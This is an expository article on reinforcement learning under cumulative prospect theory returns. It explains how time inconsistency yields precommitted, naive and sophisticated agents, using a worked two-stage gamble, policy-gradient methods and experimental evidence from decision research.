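# Which type of agent reinforcement learning on prospect-theory returns produces: precommitted, naive or sophisticated

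## What are prospect-theory returns, and what types of agent can act on them?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The usual aim is to earn as much reward as possible on average. Prospect theory, from psychology, describes how people depart from averages when they weigh gambles. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from some benchmark, mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and give unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than the odds justify. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) were the first to combine the two, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*. They had in mind systems that serve people, such as traffic lights, where it matters how travellers judge their delays as well as how long the delays are.

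For an agent that maximises prospect-theory returns, the plan with the highest value at the start of a task may no longer have the highest value halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. An agent that maximises the average return does not have this problem. A prospect-theory agent may keep to its original plan, drop it, or have allowed for the change from the beginning. Economists described these three ways of acting in the 1950s and 1960s.

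### Episodes, returns and the CPT value

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. The simplest kind assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, but a policy can also depend on the time step or on what has happened so far. An episode is one run of the process, from a randomly chosen start state to an end after a fixed number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Because every step involves chance, a policy determines only how probable each return is. Classical reinforcement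 learning aims to find the policy whose distribution of returns has the highest mean.

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, keep all of this and replace only the mean. Their agent maximises the CPT value, after cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of the original theory of 1979. For a random return X it is

C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

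The average of any quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of its tail probabilities, which give the chance that the quantity exceeds z for every z from zero up. The left-hand integral applies the function w⁺ to the tail probabilities of the utility of gains and measures the area under the resulting curve. The right-hand integral does the same for losses, using w⁻, and the CPT value is the left-hand integral minus the right-hand one. If w⁺ and w⁻ leave probabilities unchanged, the CPT value is the expected utility. If the utilities are also straight lines through zero, it is the plain mean.

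The reference point x₀ is the return that separates gains from losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no counterpart to it. When an agent maximises the mean return over episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With prospect-theory returns, the same constant can turn losses into gains and so change the agent's attitude to risk, unless the designer also raises x₀ by the total added over the episode.

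The utilities u⁺ and u⁻ measure how much a gain or loss of a given size matters to the agent. The usual forms are u⁺(x) = (x − x₀)^α for returns above the reference point x₀ and u⁻(x) = λ(x₀ − x)^α for returns below it. An exponent α below 1 makes each further unit of gain or loss count for less, so the agent is cautious about gains and inclined to gamble when it faces a loss. The factor λ is greater than 1, so losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

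The weighting functions w⁺ and w⁻ rise from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1, steeply near both ends and more gently in the middle. The common form is w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). Both functions act on cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of an outcome at least as good, or at least as bad, as a given one. The 1979 theory transformed the probability of each outcome separately, so it could predict that someone would prefer a gamble to another that was better in every respect.

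Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, illustrate the cumulative rule with a die roll that wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The weight on winning 6 is w⁺(1/6), the weight on winning 4 is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the weight on winning 2 is w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). With their estimate of γ for gains, these weights are about 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08. Each outcome has a true probability of about 0.17, so the rule overweights winning 6 and underweights winning 4 or 2.

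That estimate, like the others in standard use, comes from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure sums of money. The median α was 0.88, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these parameters, an even chance to win or lose 100 has a CPT value of about −35, although its mean is zero. The general pattern is better established than the exact estimates. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full predicted pattern of seeking risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses. But Tversky and Kahneman call the estimation problematic, vouch for their formula only at probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95, and note that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Using the standard parameters for an agent that meets one-in-a-thousand events is therefore extrapolation.

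### One value for the whole episode

A designer could apply a prospect-theory valuation to the whole return or to each reward separately, and the choice changes the problem. Suppose an episode certainly brings a reward of 1 and then a reward of −1, with the reference point at zero. The return is 0, so its CPT value is 0. Valuing each reward separately and adding the results gives 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, because the loss is multiplied by 2.25 before the gain is added. A third option is a nested valuation, which applies the prospect-theory rule at every step to the valuation of the next step.

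"Prospect-theory returns" here means only the trajectory-level objective, a single CPT value that the designer computes on the return of the whole episode as seen from its start. Lepel and Barakat optimise this objective, as do Prashanth and colleagues, who distinguish it from an earlier nested objective by Lin (2013) and note the drawback that their own has no Bellman equation.

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. It holds for the mean return because the average over a whole episode is an average of the averages from each next state onwards. The equation lets a program find the best policy one state at a time, working back from the end, so most standard methods rely on it. This approach fails for CPT values because the CPT value of a mixture of prospects is generally not the same mixture of their CPT values.

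### Why the best plan changes on the way

Suppose the agent reaches a decision point with probability p. There it can accept a sure gain a, or gamble for a larger gain b that comes with probability q. If the gamble fails, or if the agent never reaches this point, the return equals the reference point and has zero value.

At the decision point, the agent compares u⁺(a) with w⁺(q)·u⁺(b). At the start of the episode, the same two continuations were worth w⁺(p)·u⁺(a) and w⁺(pq)·u⁺(b). The gamble is therefore the better plan at the start if u⁺(a)/u⁺(b) is below w⁺(pq)/w⁺(p), and the better choice on arrival if that ratio is below w⁺(q). If probabilities are undistorted, p cancels and both thresholds equal q, but with a nonlinear w they generally differ. For p = 1/16, q = 1/2 and the median estimate for gains, the threshold is about 0.70 at the start and 0.42 on arrival. If the utility ratio is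 between those numbers, the best plan at the start is to gamble, but the best choice on arrival is to take the sure gain.

This is time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best by the same criterion when the agent re-evaluates it later. The agent's tastes have not changed and it has learned nothing surprising, but the probability of each final outcome has changed, and a nonlinear w can overweight an outcome at one probability and underweight it at another. In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, Barberis (2009) gives the example of a gambler who hopes to win five fair bets in a row. Weighting inflates the chance of this when the gambler enters the casino, when it is 1/32, but shrinks it after four wins, when it is 1/2. Barberis stresses that the agent knows the true probabilities throughout and that the weights express a taste for certain kinds of risk.

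Some weighting functions pass the test above. If w(p) is a power of p, then w(pq) = w(p)·w(q) and the thresholds agree, but only because every other outcome in the episode is worth nothing. If the path where the agent never reaches the decision point yields a gain larger than b, the weight on b, as seen from the start, becomes w(1 − p + pq) − w(1 − p). The ranking of the two continuations then depends on what would have happened on that other path.

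Decision theorists met this effect in the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells an argument by Howard Raiffa (1968), who split these choices into two stages. In both problems, the person has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The problems differ only in the other 89% of cases, where the person gets $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The common preferences amount to planning to take the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. But someone who reaches the choice and looks only at what lies ahead will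 choose the same way in both problems, and so break one of the plans.

With a curved utility but no probability weighting, the best continuation from a decision point is the same before and after the agent reaches it. A point reached with probability p contributes p times the expected utility of the final return from there, and p multiplies every continuation alike. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou, 2019) derives this consistency of expected utility from the tower rule of probability, by which an average of conditional averages is the overall average.

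That argument assumes that the agent counts the reward it has already collected and that the reference point stays fixed. If an agent is 10 ahead but ignores that gain, it will treat a setback of 5 as a loss, although the episode would still end 5 above the reference point. The same happens if the reference point moves up to the agent's current total. If either assumption fails, the agent's preferences can reverse partway through the episode, even without any effect from w.

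How general is the trouble with nonlinear weighting? Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, cite a result of Karni and Schmeidler (1991) on three attractive properties of sequential choice:

- Only the overall probabilities of final outcomes matter, however many stages of chance produce them.
- Evaluation at a decision point ignores branches that the agent can no longer reach.
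- Later choices agree with the earlier plan.

Only expected utility satisfies all of these properties. The trajectory-level CPT value depends only on the distribution of the return, so it has the property about overall probabilities and must lack at least one of the others. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that unreached branches should still count, which lets the agent keep to its plan. Nested valuations have the other two properties but not the one about overall probabilities, so the order in which chance events occur can affect the value.

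### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated

The types of agent come from a problem without risk. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives later consumption less weight according to how far off it is. Unless the discount rate is constant, the plan that is best today will not be best tomorrow. A consumer who fails to notice this keeps revising the plan and becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. One who notices can either bind the later self, for example with a savings contract ("precommitment"), or choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow" ("consistent planning").

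Pollak (1968) worked out what the unaware and the aware consumer, now usually called naive and sophisticated, would each do. Pollak also found that the two save exactly the same amounts under logarithmic utility, an early sign that agents who reason differently may still behave the same way.

Lotito reviews an example by Peter Hammond that shows how the types differ. A person would most like to try an addictive drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and least wants to become an addict. Once the person has started, addiction makes them prefer continuing to stopping. The naive person starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. The sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. The precommitted person starts and stops as planned, which is the outcome all three preferred at the outset. McClennen added that following the plan does not require physical restraints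 or contracts, because a "resolute" chooser simply acts on the earlier decision.

Barberis applied the classification to prospect theory, with probability weighting in place of discounting. His casino model has naive gamblers, sophisticated gamblers who cannot commit to a plan, and sophisticated gamblers who can, for instance by leaving their bank card at home. Mathematicians then studied the types separately. According to Huang and colleagues, Xu and Zhou (2013) solved the problem of when a precommitted agent should stop a gamble under distorted probabilities, while Ebert and Strack treated naive agents in 2015 and sophisticated ones in 2017.

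Several reinforcement learning researchers had already looked for precommitted solutions under particular criteria, such as one that trades the mean of the outcome against its variance. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, developed a framework for training sophisticated agents. Their general criterion covers other sources of inconsistency, but the definitions also apply to prospect-theory returns. Suppose that at every step t the agent could compute the CPT value of the final return from its current state, including the reward already received, under any policy for the remaining steps.

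- A precommitted agent finds the policy with the highest value at step 0 and carries it out to the end.
- A naive agent finds the policy with the highest value at step t, takes its first action, and at step t + 1 starts over.
- A sophisticated agent chooses the action at step t that has the highest value given the actions it will in fact take afterwards. The result is an equilibrium policy: no single later decision point would gain by deviating from it, given the rest.

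A program can be naive without having beliefs about itself. It is naive if its calculation at each step uses the newly computed plan as the forecast of its later actions, and that forecast is wrong. When the problem is time-consistent, the forecast is right and all the types act alike.

By construction, no policy has a higher value at step 0 than the precommitted agent's. Lesmana and Pun argue that this does not settle which type to build. Over a long task, the environment may drift from what the agent expected at the start, and a plan that withstands re-evaluation is then worth more than one that was best only under those expectations. Huang and colleagues decline to rank the types and treat the theory as a description of how different agents behave.

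Together, u, w and x₀ determine how an agent ranks distributions of returns, but not whether it is precommitted, naive or sophisticated. That also depends on when the agent does the ranking, how often it repeats it, and what it assumes about its own later actions. Huang and colleagues turn a naive agent into a sophisticated one while holding its preferences constant. They take the naive agent's stopping rule as the forecast of later behaviour, compute the best response to that forecast, and repeat the process with each new rule until the rule stops changing. The final rule is an equilibrium, which is sometimes reached in a single round.

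An agent's type therefore depends on the training objective, the training procedure and its starting states, what the policy can remember, and what the agent computes while it runs. If training finds the policy with the highest CPT value from the start of the episode, a robot that only executes that policy is precommitted. It needs no commitment device or willpower, because no part of it re-evaluates the plan. The robot becomes naive if it is given a planner that, at every step, searches for the plan with the highest CPT value from the current state, using the same utilities, weights and reference point.

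## How does each type behave in one small problem?

The problem has two decision points. The episode starts at the root, where the agent either takes a sure 950 and stops or enters a gamble. The gamble ends the episode with nothing with probability 0.75 and leads to state B with probability 0.25. At B, the agent chooses between Safe, which pays 3,000 for certain, and Risky, which pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. There are no intermediate rewards, so the return is the final payment.

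Utility is linear here and the reference point is 0, which leaves the weighting function as the only source of time inconsistency. Every outcome is then zero or a gain, so the loss factor λ has no effect. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, the weights are w(0.2) ≈ 0.261, w(0.25) ≈ 0.291 and w(0.8) ≈ 0.607.

Seen from the root, "enter, then Risky" is a 0.2 chance of 4,000, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The options have these CPT values:

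- From the root, "enter, then Risky" is worth 4,000 × w(0.2) ≈ 1,043.
- From the root, "enter, then Safe" is worth 3,000 × w(0.25) ≈ 872.
- At B, Safe is worth 3,000.
- At B, Risky is worth 4,000 × w(0.8) ≈ 2,430.

Choosing Risky over Safe always cuts the chance of winning by a fifth and raises the prize by a third. From the root, the chance falls from 0.25 to 0.2, which lowers its weight by only about 10%, so the larger prize makes Risky the better choice. At B, the chance falls from 1 to 0.8, which lowers its weight by about 39%. The larger prize no longer makes up for that drop, so Safe is better.

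### What the agents do

The precommitted agent compares 950, 872 and 1,043 at the root, enters, and plays Risky if it gets to B.

The naive agent makes the same comparison and enters with the same plan. If it reaches B, it compares again, values Safe at 3,000 and the alternative at 2,430, and plays Safe. Its actual behavior is therefore "enter, then Safe", a lottery worth 872 from the root, which is less than the 950 it turned down.

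The sophisticated agent first works out what it would do at B. It would play Safe there, so entering gives it a 0.25 chance of 3,000. That chance is worth 872, so the agent takes the sure 950 instead. It cannot choose the plan worth 1,043 because it would not follow that plan at B.

| Type | Planned action | Actual action | Root value of actual behaviour | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Enter, then Risky | Enter, then Risky | 1,043 | 800 |
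| Naive | Enter, then Risky | Enter, then Safe | 872 | 750 |
| Sophisticated | Take 950 | Take 950 | 950 | 950 |

The last two columns rank the agents differently. The precommitted agent has the highest root value, as it must, but the sophisticated agent earns the most on average. An agent that maximised the mean return would also take the 950, but for a different reason, because at B it would play Risky, whose mean of 3,200 is higher than 3,000. The naive agent ranks last in both columns. It behaves exactly like the precommitted agent until it reaches B, which happens in only a quarter of the episodes in which it enters.

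### How much depends on the numbers

The three agents each behave differently only if the sure amount is between 872 and 1,043, as 950 is. If it were 800, the sophisticated agent would also enter, knowing that it would play Safe, and would behave like the naive agent. If it were 1,100, all three would take it and never reach B.

The conflict at B is more robust. Barberis uses a single γ of 0.65, a compromise between the estimates for gains and losses. With that value, the two plans for entering are worth about 1,040 and 880 from the root, and Risky is worth about 2,560 at B, so all the choices stay the same. But with curved utility, at the median exponent of 0.88, "enter, then Risky" is only as good as a sure 868, and "enter, then Safe" as good as a sure 737. Every type would then take the 950, and the designer would have to lower it to, say, 800 to separate them again. The reversal at B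 remains, since Risky is as good there as a sure 2,270.

The reversal also depends on the branch that misses B paying zero. If that branch paid 5,000, then from the root, Risky at B would contribute 4,000 × (w(0.95) − w(0.75)) ≈ 900, and Safe would contribute 3,000 × (1 − w(0.75)) ≈ 1,295. The best plan would then be Safe, which is also the best choice on arrival, so there would be no inconsistency.

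There is one complication at the root. The best policy for a CPT objective sometimes has to randomise, and this is such a case. Let the agent enter with probability 0.9, otherwise take the 950, and play Risky at B. Its return is 4,000 with probability 0.18, 950 with probability 0.10 and 0 with probability 0.72. The CPT value is

4,000 × w(0.18) + 950 × (w(0.28) − w(0.18)) ≈ 991 + 57 = 1,048.

The agent's chance of 4,000 falls by a tenth, but the weight on that prize falls by only a twentieth, and the new chance of 950 more than makes up for the loss. The best probability of entering is just under 0.9. Randomising between Safe and Risky at B only lowers the root value.

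Strictly, the precommitted agent enters about nine times in ten. Mixing adds only 5 to a value of 1,043, which is small enough to ignore when using the example to tell the types apart. The agent must also commit to the result of the draw. If the draw selects the sure 950, an agent that re-evaluates at that moment compares 950 with 1,043 and prefers to enter. The sophisticated agent does not mix, because any mixture of the sure 950 and "enter, then Safe" is worth less than the 950 alone.

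### The two-stage problem behind the example

The options at B, and the 0.25 chance of getting there, come from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). Their questions were hypothetical, with amounts in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was close to a family's median monthly income. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This reversal of preference when both chances are scaled down by the same factor is called the common-ratio effect. The example's values at B and at the root show the same reversal.

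Kahneman and Tversky then gave 141 people the two-stage version. The game had a 75% chance of ending with nothing and otherwise led to a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The subjects had to choose before the game started, without knowing whether they would reach the second stage. Seventy-eight percent chose the sure 3,000.

It would be easy to read this as people behaving like the naive agent, who also ends up with Safe. But the naive agent plans Risky. Subjects who must fix their choice in advance are choosing from the root, and nothing they feel later can change it. All three types would answer Risky under that rule, because the rule supplies the commitment that the sophisticated agent lacks. Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was that people disregard the stage that both options share, which they called the isolation effect. A trajectory-level CPT value cannot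 reproduce this, as it depends only on the overall chances of the final outcomes. The example therefore shows what an agent does when it maximises the formula, and most of the people who inspired the example did something else. (The sure 950 has no counterpart in their study. Without it, the sophisticated agent would have no way to avoid B.)

*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested "timing independence", the principle that people choose alike whether they commit before the first stage or decide after it. The experiment used real money and found violations of the principle. In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999), 40 students bid for the right to play such games. For one game, the average bid was £4.51 when the player could choose after the first stage and £2.42, or 46% less, when the player had to choose before it.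 In the other two games, having to choose beforehand lowered the average bid by 42% and 48%.

A sophisticated agent would prefer to decide early whenever the two versions differed for it, since being bound raises its root value in the example from 950 to 1,043. In Hey and Paradiso's games, the example's utility and weights favour the riskier option both before and after the first stage, so no type should have cared about the timing. Something other than probability weighting made their subjects dislike deciding early. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may be uncertain about their future preferences or like to put decisions off.

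*Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) tested what people choose once they reach the decision point. Each subject made one choice, for real money, between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose immediately, while another chose only after surviving a draw with a 25% chance of success. Of the 48 people who chose immediately, 56% took the risk, compared with 48% of the 50 survivors. If the survivors had followed a plan made before the draw, when the gamble looks better, more of them should have taken the risk than in the other group. The difference went the other way and was not statistically significant. In hypothetical questions afterwards, the same subject pool showed a strong common-ratio effect, with the share choosing the risk rising from 53% to 88% as the chances of winning shrank.

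This counts against people acting like the precommitted agent, though with about 50 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The experiment cannot separate naive from sophisticated behaviour, because Cubitt and colleagues did not ask for a plan beforehand or offer a way out. The underlying reversal also varies systematically with how experimenters design and run the study, according to *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025), which reexamined 14,909 observations from 39 articles.

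### What the example leaves out

The original example has no losses, and losses can reverse the direction of the inconsistency. Suppose both payments at B are negative, so that the agent either loses 3,000 for certain or has an 80% chance of losing 4,000. With the median γ of 0.69 for losses, the weighted loss from the root is about 881 for Safe and 1,028 for Risky, so the agent plans to accept the sure loss. At B, the figures become 3,000 and 2,676, so the naive agent gambles. (λ multiplies all of these figures equally, so it doesn't change the comparisons.) The naive agent is therefore more reckless than it intended, whereas in the original example it is more cautious.

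In Barberis's casino model, the naive gambler typically plans to keep gambling while winning and stop once losses build up, but then does the reverse. The sophisticated gambler who cannot commit foresees that this behavior would lead to small wins and large losses, so he almost always stays out. Often, though, the types behave the same. Over five rounds of fair bets, the naive gambler enters for only 1,813 of the 8,000 parameter combinations Barberis tried, and the standard median estimates are not among those 1,813.

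The problem also has only one route to B, and the agent always arrives there having collected nothing. If a second route led to B with 2,000 already collected, Safe would bring the return to 5,000 and Risky to either 6,000 or 2,000. The best plan from the root might then call for different actions at B depending on how the agent got there. Barberis excludes such plans by allowing only those that depend on the gambler's current winnings, regardless of how the gambler reached them.

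This example has only three plans to compare at the root and one later choice to foresee. Five rounds in the casino have 15 decision points, and Barberis has to value the candidate plans one at a time to find the best initial one. A naive agent can change its mind at each of those points, and a sophisticated agent has to forecast later choices that themselves depend on forecasts.

Sophistication can also look worse in a longer problem than it does here. In this example the sophisticated agent does better than the naive one, because both would play Safe at B, and taking the 950 is better at the root. No other plan beats the sophisticated agent's at both points. But Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, constructs a continuous-time problem, with no chance events and a different source of inconsistency, in which the only equilibrium is worse than another available plan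 at every moment before the end. In discrete time, no plan can beat the equilibrium at the last decision, where the agent picks the best option, but Zhang notes that another plan can still beat it at every earlier decision.

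## What does training once on whole episodes produce?

Unlike the agents in the small problem, a learning program usually doesn't know the odds and can't compare every plan. It runs a policy for many episodes and adjusts it based on the returns. Suppose a designer trains the program this way before deployment, always adjusting the policy to raise one CPT value computed from the start of the episode, and then freezes the policy. If training succeeds, the frozen policy acts like the precommitted agent.

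### Searching with one number per policy

Prashanth and colleagues split the task into estimating the CPT value of a policy and improving the policy.

To estimate the value, the program runs n episodes and sorts their returns. An ordinary average would give each return a weight of 1/n, but here the weight depends on rank. If all the returns are gains, the best one gets a weight of about w⁺(1/n), the second best gets w⁺(2/n) − w⁺(1/n), and so on. Losses get their weights the same way, starting from the worst return and using w⁻. With 100 episodes and γ = 0.61, the best return has a weight of about 0.055 instead of 0.01.

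A few lucky episodes can therefore move the estimate a lot. If the slope of w is bounded, keeping the error within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, as for an ordinary average. The weighting functions that fit people best are infinitely steep at 0 and 1, and for these the guarantee weakens to 1/ε^(2/h) episodes, where h is below 1 and depends on how sharply w rises at the ends. For the standard formula with γ = 0.61, h is also 0.61, so halving the error takes almost ten times as many episodes instead of four times.

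To improve the policy, the program uses a method called simultaneous perturbation. It shifts every parameter up or down at random by the same small amount and runs a batch of episodes, then runs another batch with every shift reversed. It compares the two estimated CPT values and moves the parameters in the direction that gave the higher one. This takes only two batches per step, however many parameters the policy has. But small batches give biased estimates, and the program magnifies the bias when it divides the difference between the two estimates by the size of the shift. The shift shrinks during training, so the batches have to grow fast enough to offset this.

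Prashanth and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic lights, counting a journey as a gain if its delay was shorter than under lights on a fixed timetable. They trained one controller on the CPT value, one on prospect-theory utilities without probability weighting, and one on the average delay. After 200 training iterations, they froze each policy and ran it in 100 new simulations. The controller trained on the CPT value achieved the highest CPT value, followed by the one trained on utilities, as one would hope when the test uses the same criterion as the training. This shows that the search works and that probability weighting changes the policy it finds.

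This procedure only compares how well complete policies do when judged from the start of an episode, and never evaluates anything from the middle of one.

### How a single action gets its credit

Lepel and Barakat use more information from each episode. They start from REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method. For each episode, REINFORCE computes the score, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the actions taken more likely. It multiplies the score by the return and averages over episodes, so actions from high-return episodes become more likely and the others less likely.

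Lepel and Barakat proved that for a CPT objective the correct multiplier is φ(R) instead of the return R:

∇J(θ) = E[ φ(R) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

φ(v) = ∫₀^{u⁺(v)} w⁺′(P(u⁺(R) > z)) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(v)} w⁻′(P(u⁻(R) > z)) dz

Here J is the CPT value of the policy with parameters θ, π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t after the history hₜ, and w′ is the slope of w. The probabilities inside the integrals are those of whole-episode returns under the current policy.

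The proof treats gains and losses separately. With finitely many possible returns, the value of the gains is a sum over steps in utility. Each step contributes its height times w⁺ of the probability that an episode reaches it. A small change to the policy changes these probabilities, and by the chain rule each change is multiplied by the slope of w⁺ at that probability. For an episode that ends in a gain, φ(R) is the sum of height times slope over every step the episode reaches. Losses work the same way with the opposite sign. If w does not change the probabilities, φ(R) is the utility of the return, and if utility is also linear, the method becomes ordinary REINFORCE.

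The probabilities inside φ are unknown, so the program estimates them from a second batch of episodes, again by sorting. (Lepel and Barakat's code reuses the first batch.) The sorting adds little computing time. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, rather than with the number itself as in simultaneous perturbation. In a comparison on square grids of side 3, 5 and 9, simultaneous perturbation performed worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient kept performing well.

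### The update at B

Suppose the agent from the small problem always enters the gamble and, early in training, plays Safe and Risky equally often at B. It then wins at least 3,000 in 22.5% of all episodes and 4,000 in 10%. The slope of w is about 0.60 at 0.225 and 0.91 at 0.1. This gives

φ(3,000) ≈ 3,000 × 0.60 ≈ 1,795

φ(4,000) ≈ 1,795 + 1,000 × 0.91 ≈ 2,709

where the products use unrounded slopes. Safe always earns 1,795. Risky earns 2,709 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so its average credit is about 2,167, and the update makes Risky more likely. This remains true at every mixture of the two actions, so as long as the agent keeps entering, training drives it to Risky.

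The same calculation gives a different answer if the rest of the episode changes:

| Training episodes | Average credit for Safe | Average credit for Risky | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the root; missing B pays 0 | 1,795 | 2,167 | Risky |
| Start at the root; missing B pays 5,000 | 9,145 | 8,133 | Safe |
| Start at B | 3,997 | 3,601 | Safe |

The choice at B and its payments are the same in all three rows. The rows differ in the distribution of returns over the whole episode, which sets the slopes of w. In the second row, a payment that the agent can no longer receive once it is at B reverses the update. The credit measures how much an action at B adds to the valuation at the start, and the precommitted agent chooses on the same basis.

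After training, the agent chooses Risky at B with high probability. It doesn't foresee that it would prefer Safe if it compared the options there, and it doesn't need to bind itself because nothing makes it compare them. "Precommitted" therefore describes how the agent behaves and which valuation shaped it. The label applies only while the policy stays frozen, since further training from B could change the action.

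### What the search can miss

By definition, the precommitted agent carries out the best plan from the start. Lepel and Barakat prove that their algorithm converges to the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. This is a weaker result, because a stationary point can be the best policy overall or only the best among similar policies.

The small problem contains such a trap. When the sure 950 is available again and the policy already plays Risky whenever it reaches B, always taking the 950 is worth 950, and always entering is worth 1,043. But entering in one episode out of fifty is worth only about 941. The rare entries make the 950 slightly less than certain, and because w is so steep near 1, this lowers the value more than the small chance of 4,000 raises it. The value starts to rise only when the agent enters in more than about 2.5% of episodes, so a policy that begins training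 below that level will learn never to enter.

This is a precommitted agent whose training stopped at the wrong plan. It looks sophisticated because it turns down the gamble and takes the 950, but it does not forecast its behaviour at B, where it would play Risky. Training avoids this trap if the starting policy is more even. For example, if the policy enters half the time and plays each action at B half the time, the first update raises the probabilities of both entering and playing Risky.

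Lepel and Barakat also ran into local optima in practice. They changed the last layer of their neural networks to keep any action's probability from vanishing too early, which reduces the risk of getting stuck in one but doesn't eliminate it.

Their proofs also require the slope of w to change smoothly and stay finite. The standard formula does not meet this condition at probabilities 0 and 1, so they propose a version that trims both ends and rescales the rest. With such a function, reducing the gradient to size ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes in total. The trimming matters most for very rare and nearly certain outcomes, where the standard formula was already an extrapolation from the data.

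Training can only find policies that the program can represent. If the best plan treats B differently depending on what the agent has already collected, a policy that observes only the current state cannot carry it out unless the designer adds the reward so far to its observations. Most of the networks in these experiments had no memory, which was reportedly sufficient for their simple tasks. The resulting agent is precommitted to the best plan the program can represent, or to a local optimum among those plans.

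The class must also include randomised policies. The sure 950 gave one case where mixing helps, but only slightly. Lepel and Barakat construct a sharper one with a single decision. Action A pays 1 for certain, while action B pays 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. (This B is an action and has nothing to do with state B.) Utility is linear, and the weighting function is

w(x) = 5x for x up to 0.1, and 0.5 + (5/9)(x − 0.1) above that

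so the best tenth of outcomes receives half of the total weight. Choosing A always has a CPT value of 1. Choosing B always is worth 1.5 × w(0.5) ≈ 1.08. But if the agent chooses B one time in five, it gets 1.5 in exactly a tenth of the episodes, 1 in eight tenths and 0 in the remaining tenth. The value is then

w(0.9) + 0.5 × w(0.1) ≈ 0.94 + 0.25 = 1.19

Every deterministic policy scores well below the best randomized one. The best policy wins the top prize just often enough to fill the overweighted tenth of the probability, because gambling more would add failures for little extra weight. Without probability weighting, a randomized policy could not beat every deterministic one, because the value of a mixture would be the average of the values of its parts.

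Lepel and Barakat trained their algorithm on this problem 100 times at each of several batch sizes. The policy approached the right mixture with large batches but gambled too often with small ones. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The batch size can therefore affect how much risk an agent takes, even when its designer has specified u, w and x₀ exactly.

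### What the experiments can show about the type

Lepel and Barakat's clearest demonstration uses two bandits, tasks with a single decision and an immediate reward. In the gain bandit, the safe action gives a reward of 2 and the risky one gives 5 or 0 with equal probability. In the loss bandit, every reward has the opposite sign. They trained three learners on each task for 1,000 episodes in batches of 10, with five random seeds. The first maximised the average reward, and the second maximised an exponential utility that is risk-averse at every reward level. The third used prospect theory with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and a reference point of 0.

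| Learner | Gain bandit | Loss bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Risky | Safe |
| Exponential utility | Safe | Safe |
| Prospect theory | Safe | Risky |

Only the prospect-theory learner was cautious about gains and took risks with losses, the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found in people.

The utility function alone can explain this result. For gains, 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 is greater than 0.5 × 5^0.6 ≈ 1.31. For losses, λ multiplies both figures, and the agent prefers the option with the smaller one. The paper's main text describes a weighting function that underweights a probability of one half, which would favor the same choices. But the coefficients listed in its appendix leave probabilities undistorted, on the only reading that makes them a valid weighting function. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can learn the effects of a curved utility and a reference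 point, but it doesn't test probability weighting.

It also can't reveal the agent's type, because there is no later decision.

A task with more steps can separate the types only if some chance event falls between the start and a later choice, as in the 25% draw before B. In another of their tasks, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards a goal worth 50,000, and can visit a square that gives 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and −1,000 otherwise. The policy trained with a weighting function that inflates small probabilities was more likely to step onto that square than one trained on exponential utility. But movement on this grid is deterministic, so an agent that had settled on a route would face the same odds next to the square as at the start, and would have no reason to change its route when it re-evaluated.

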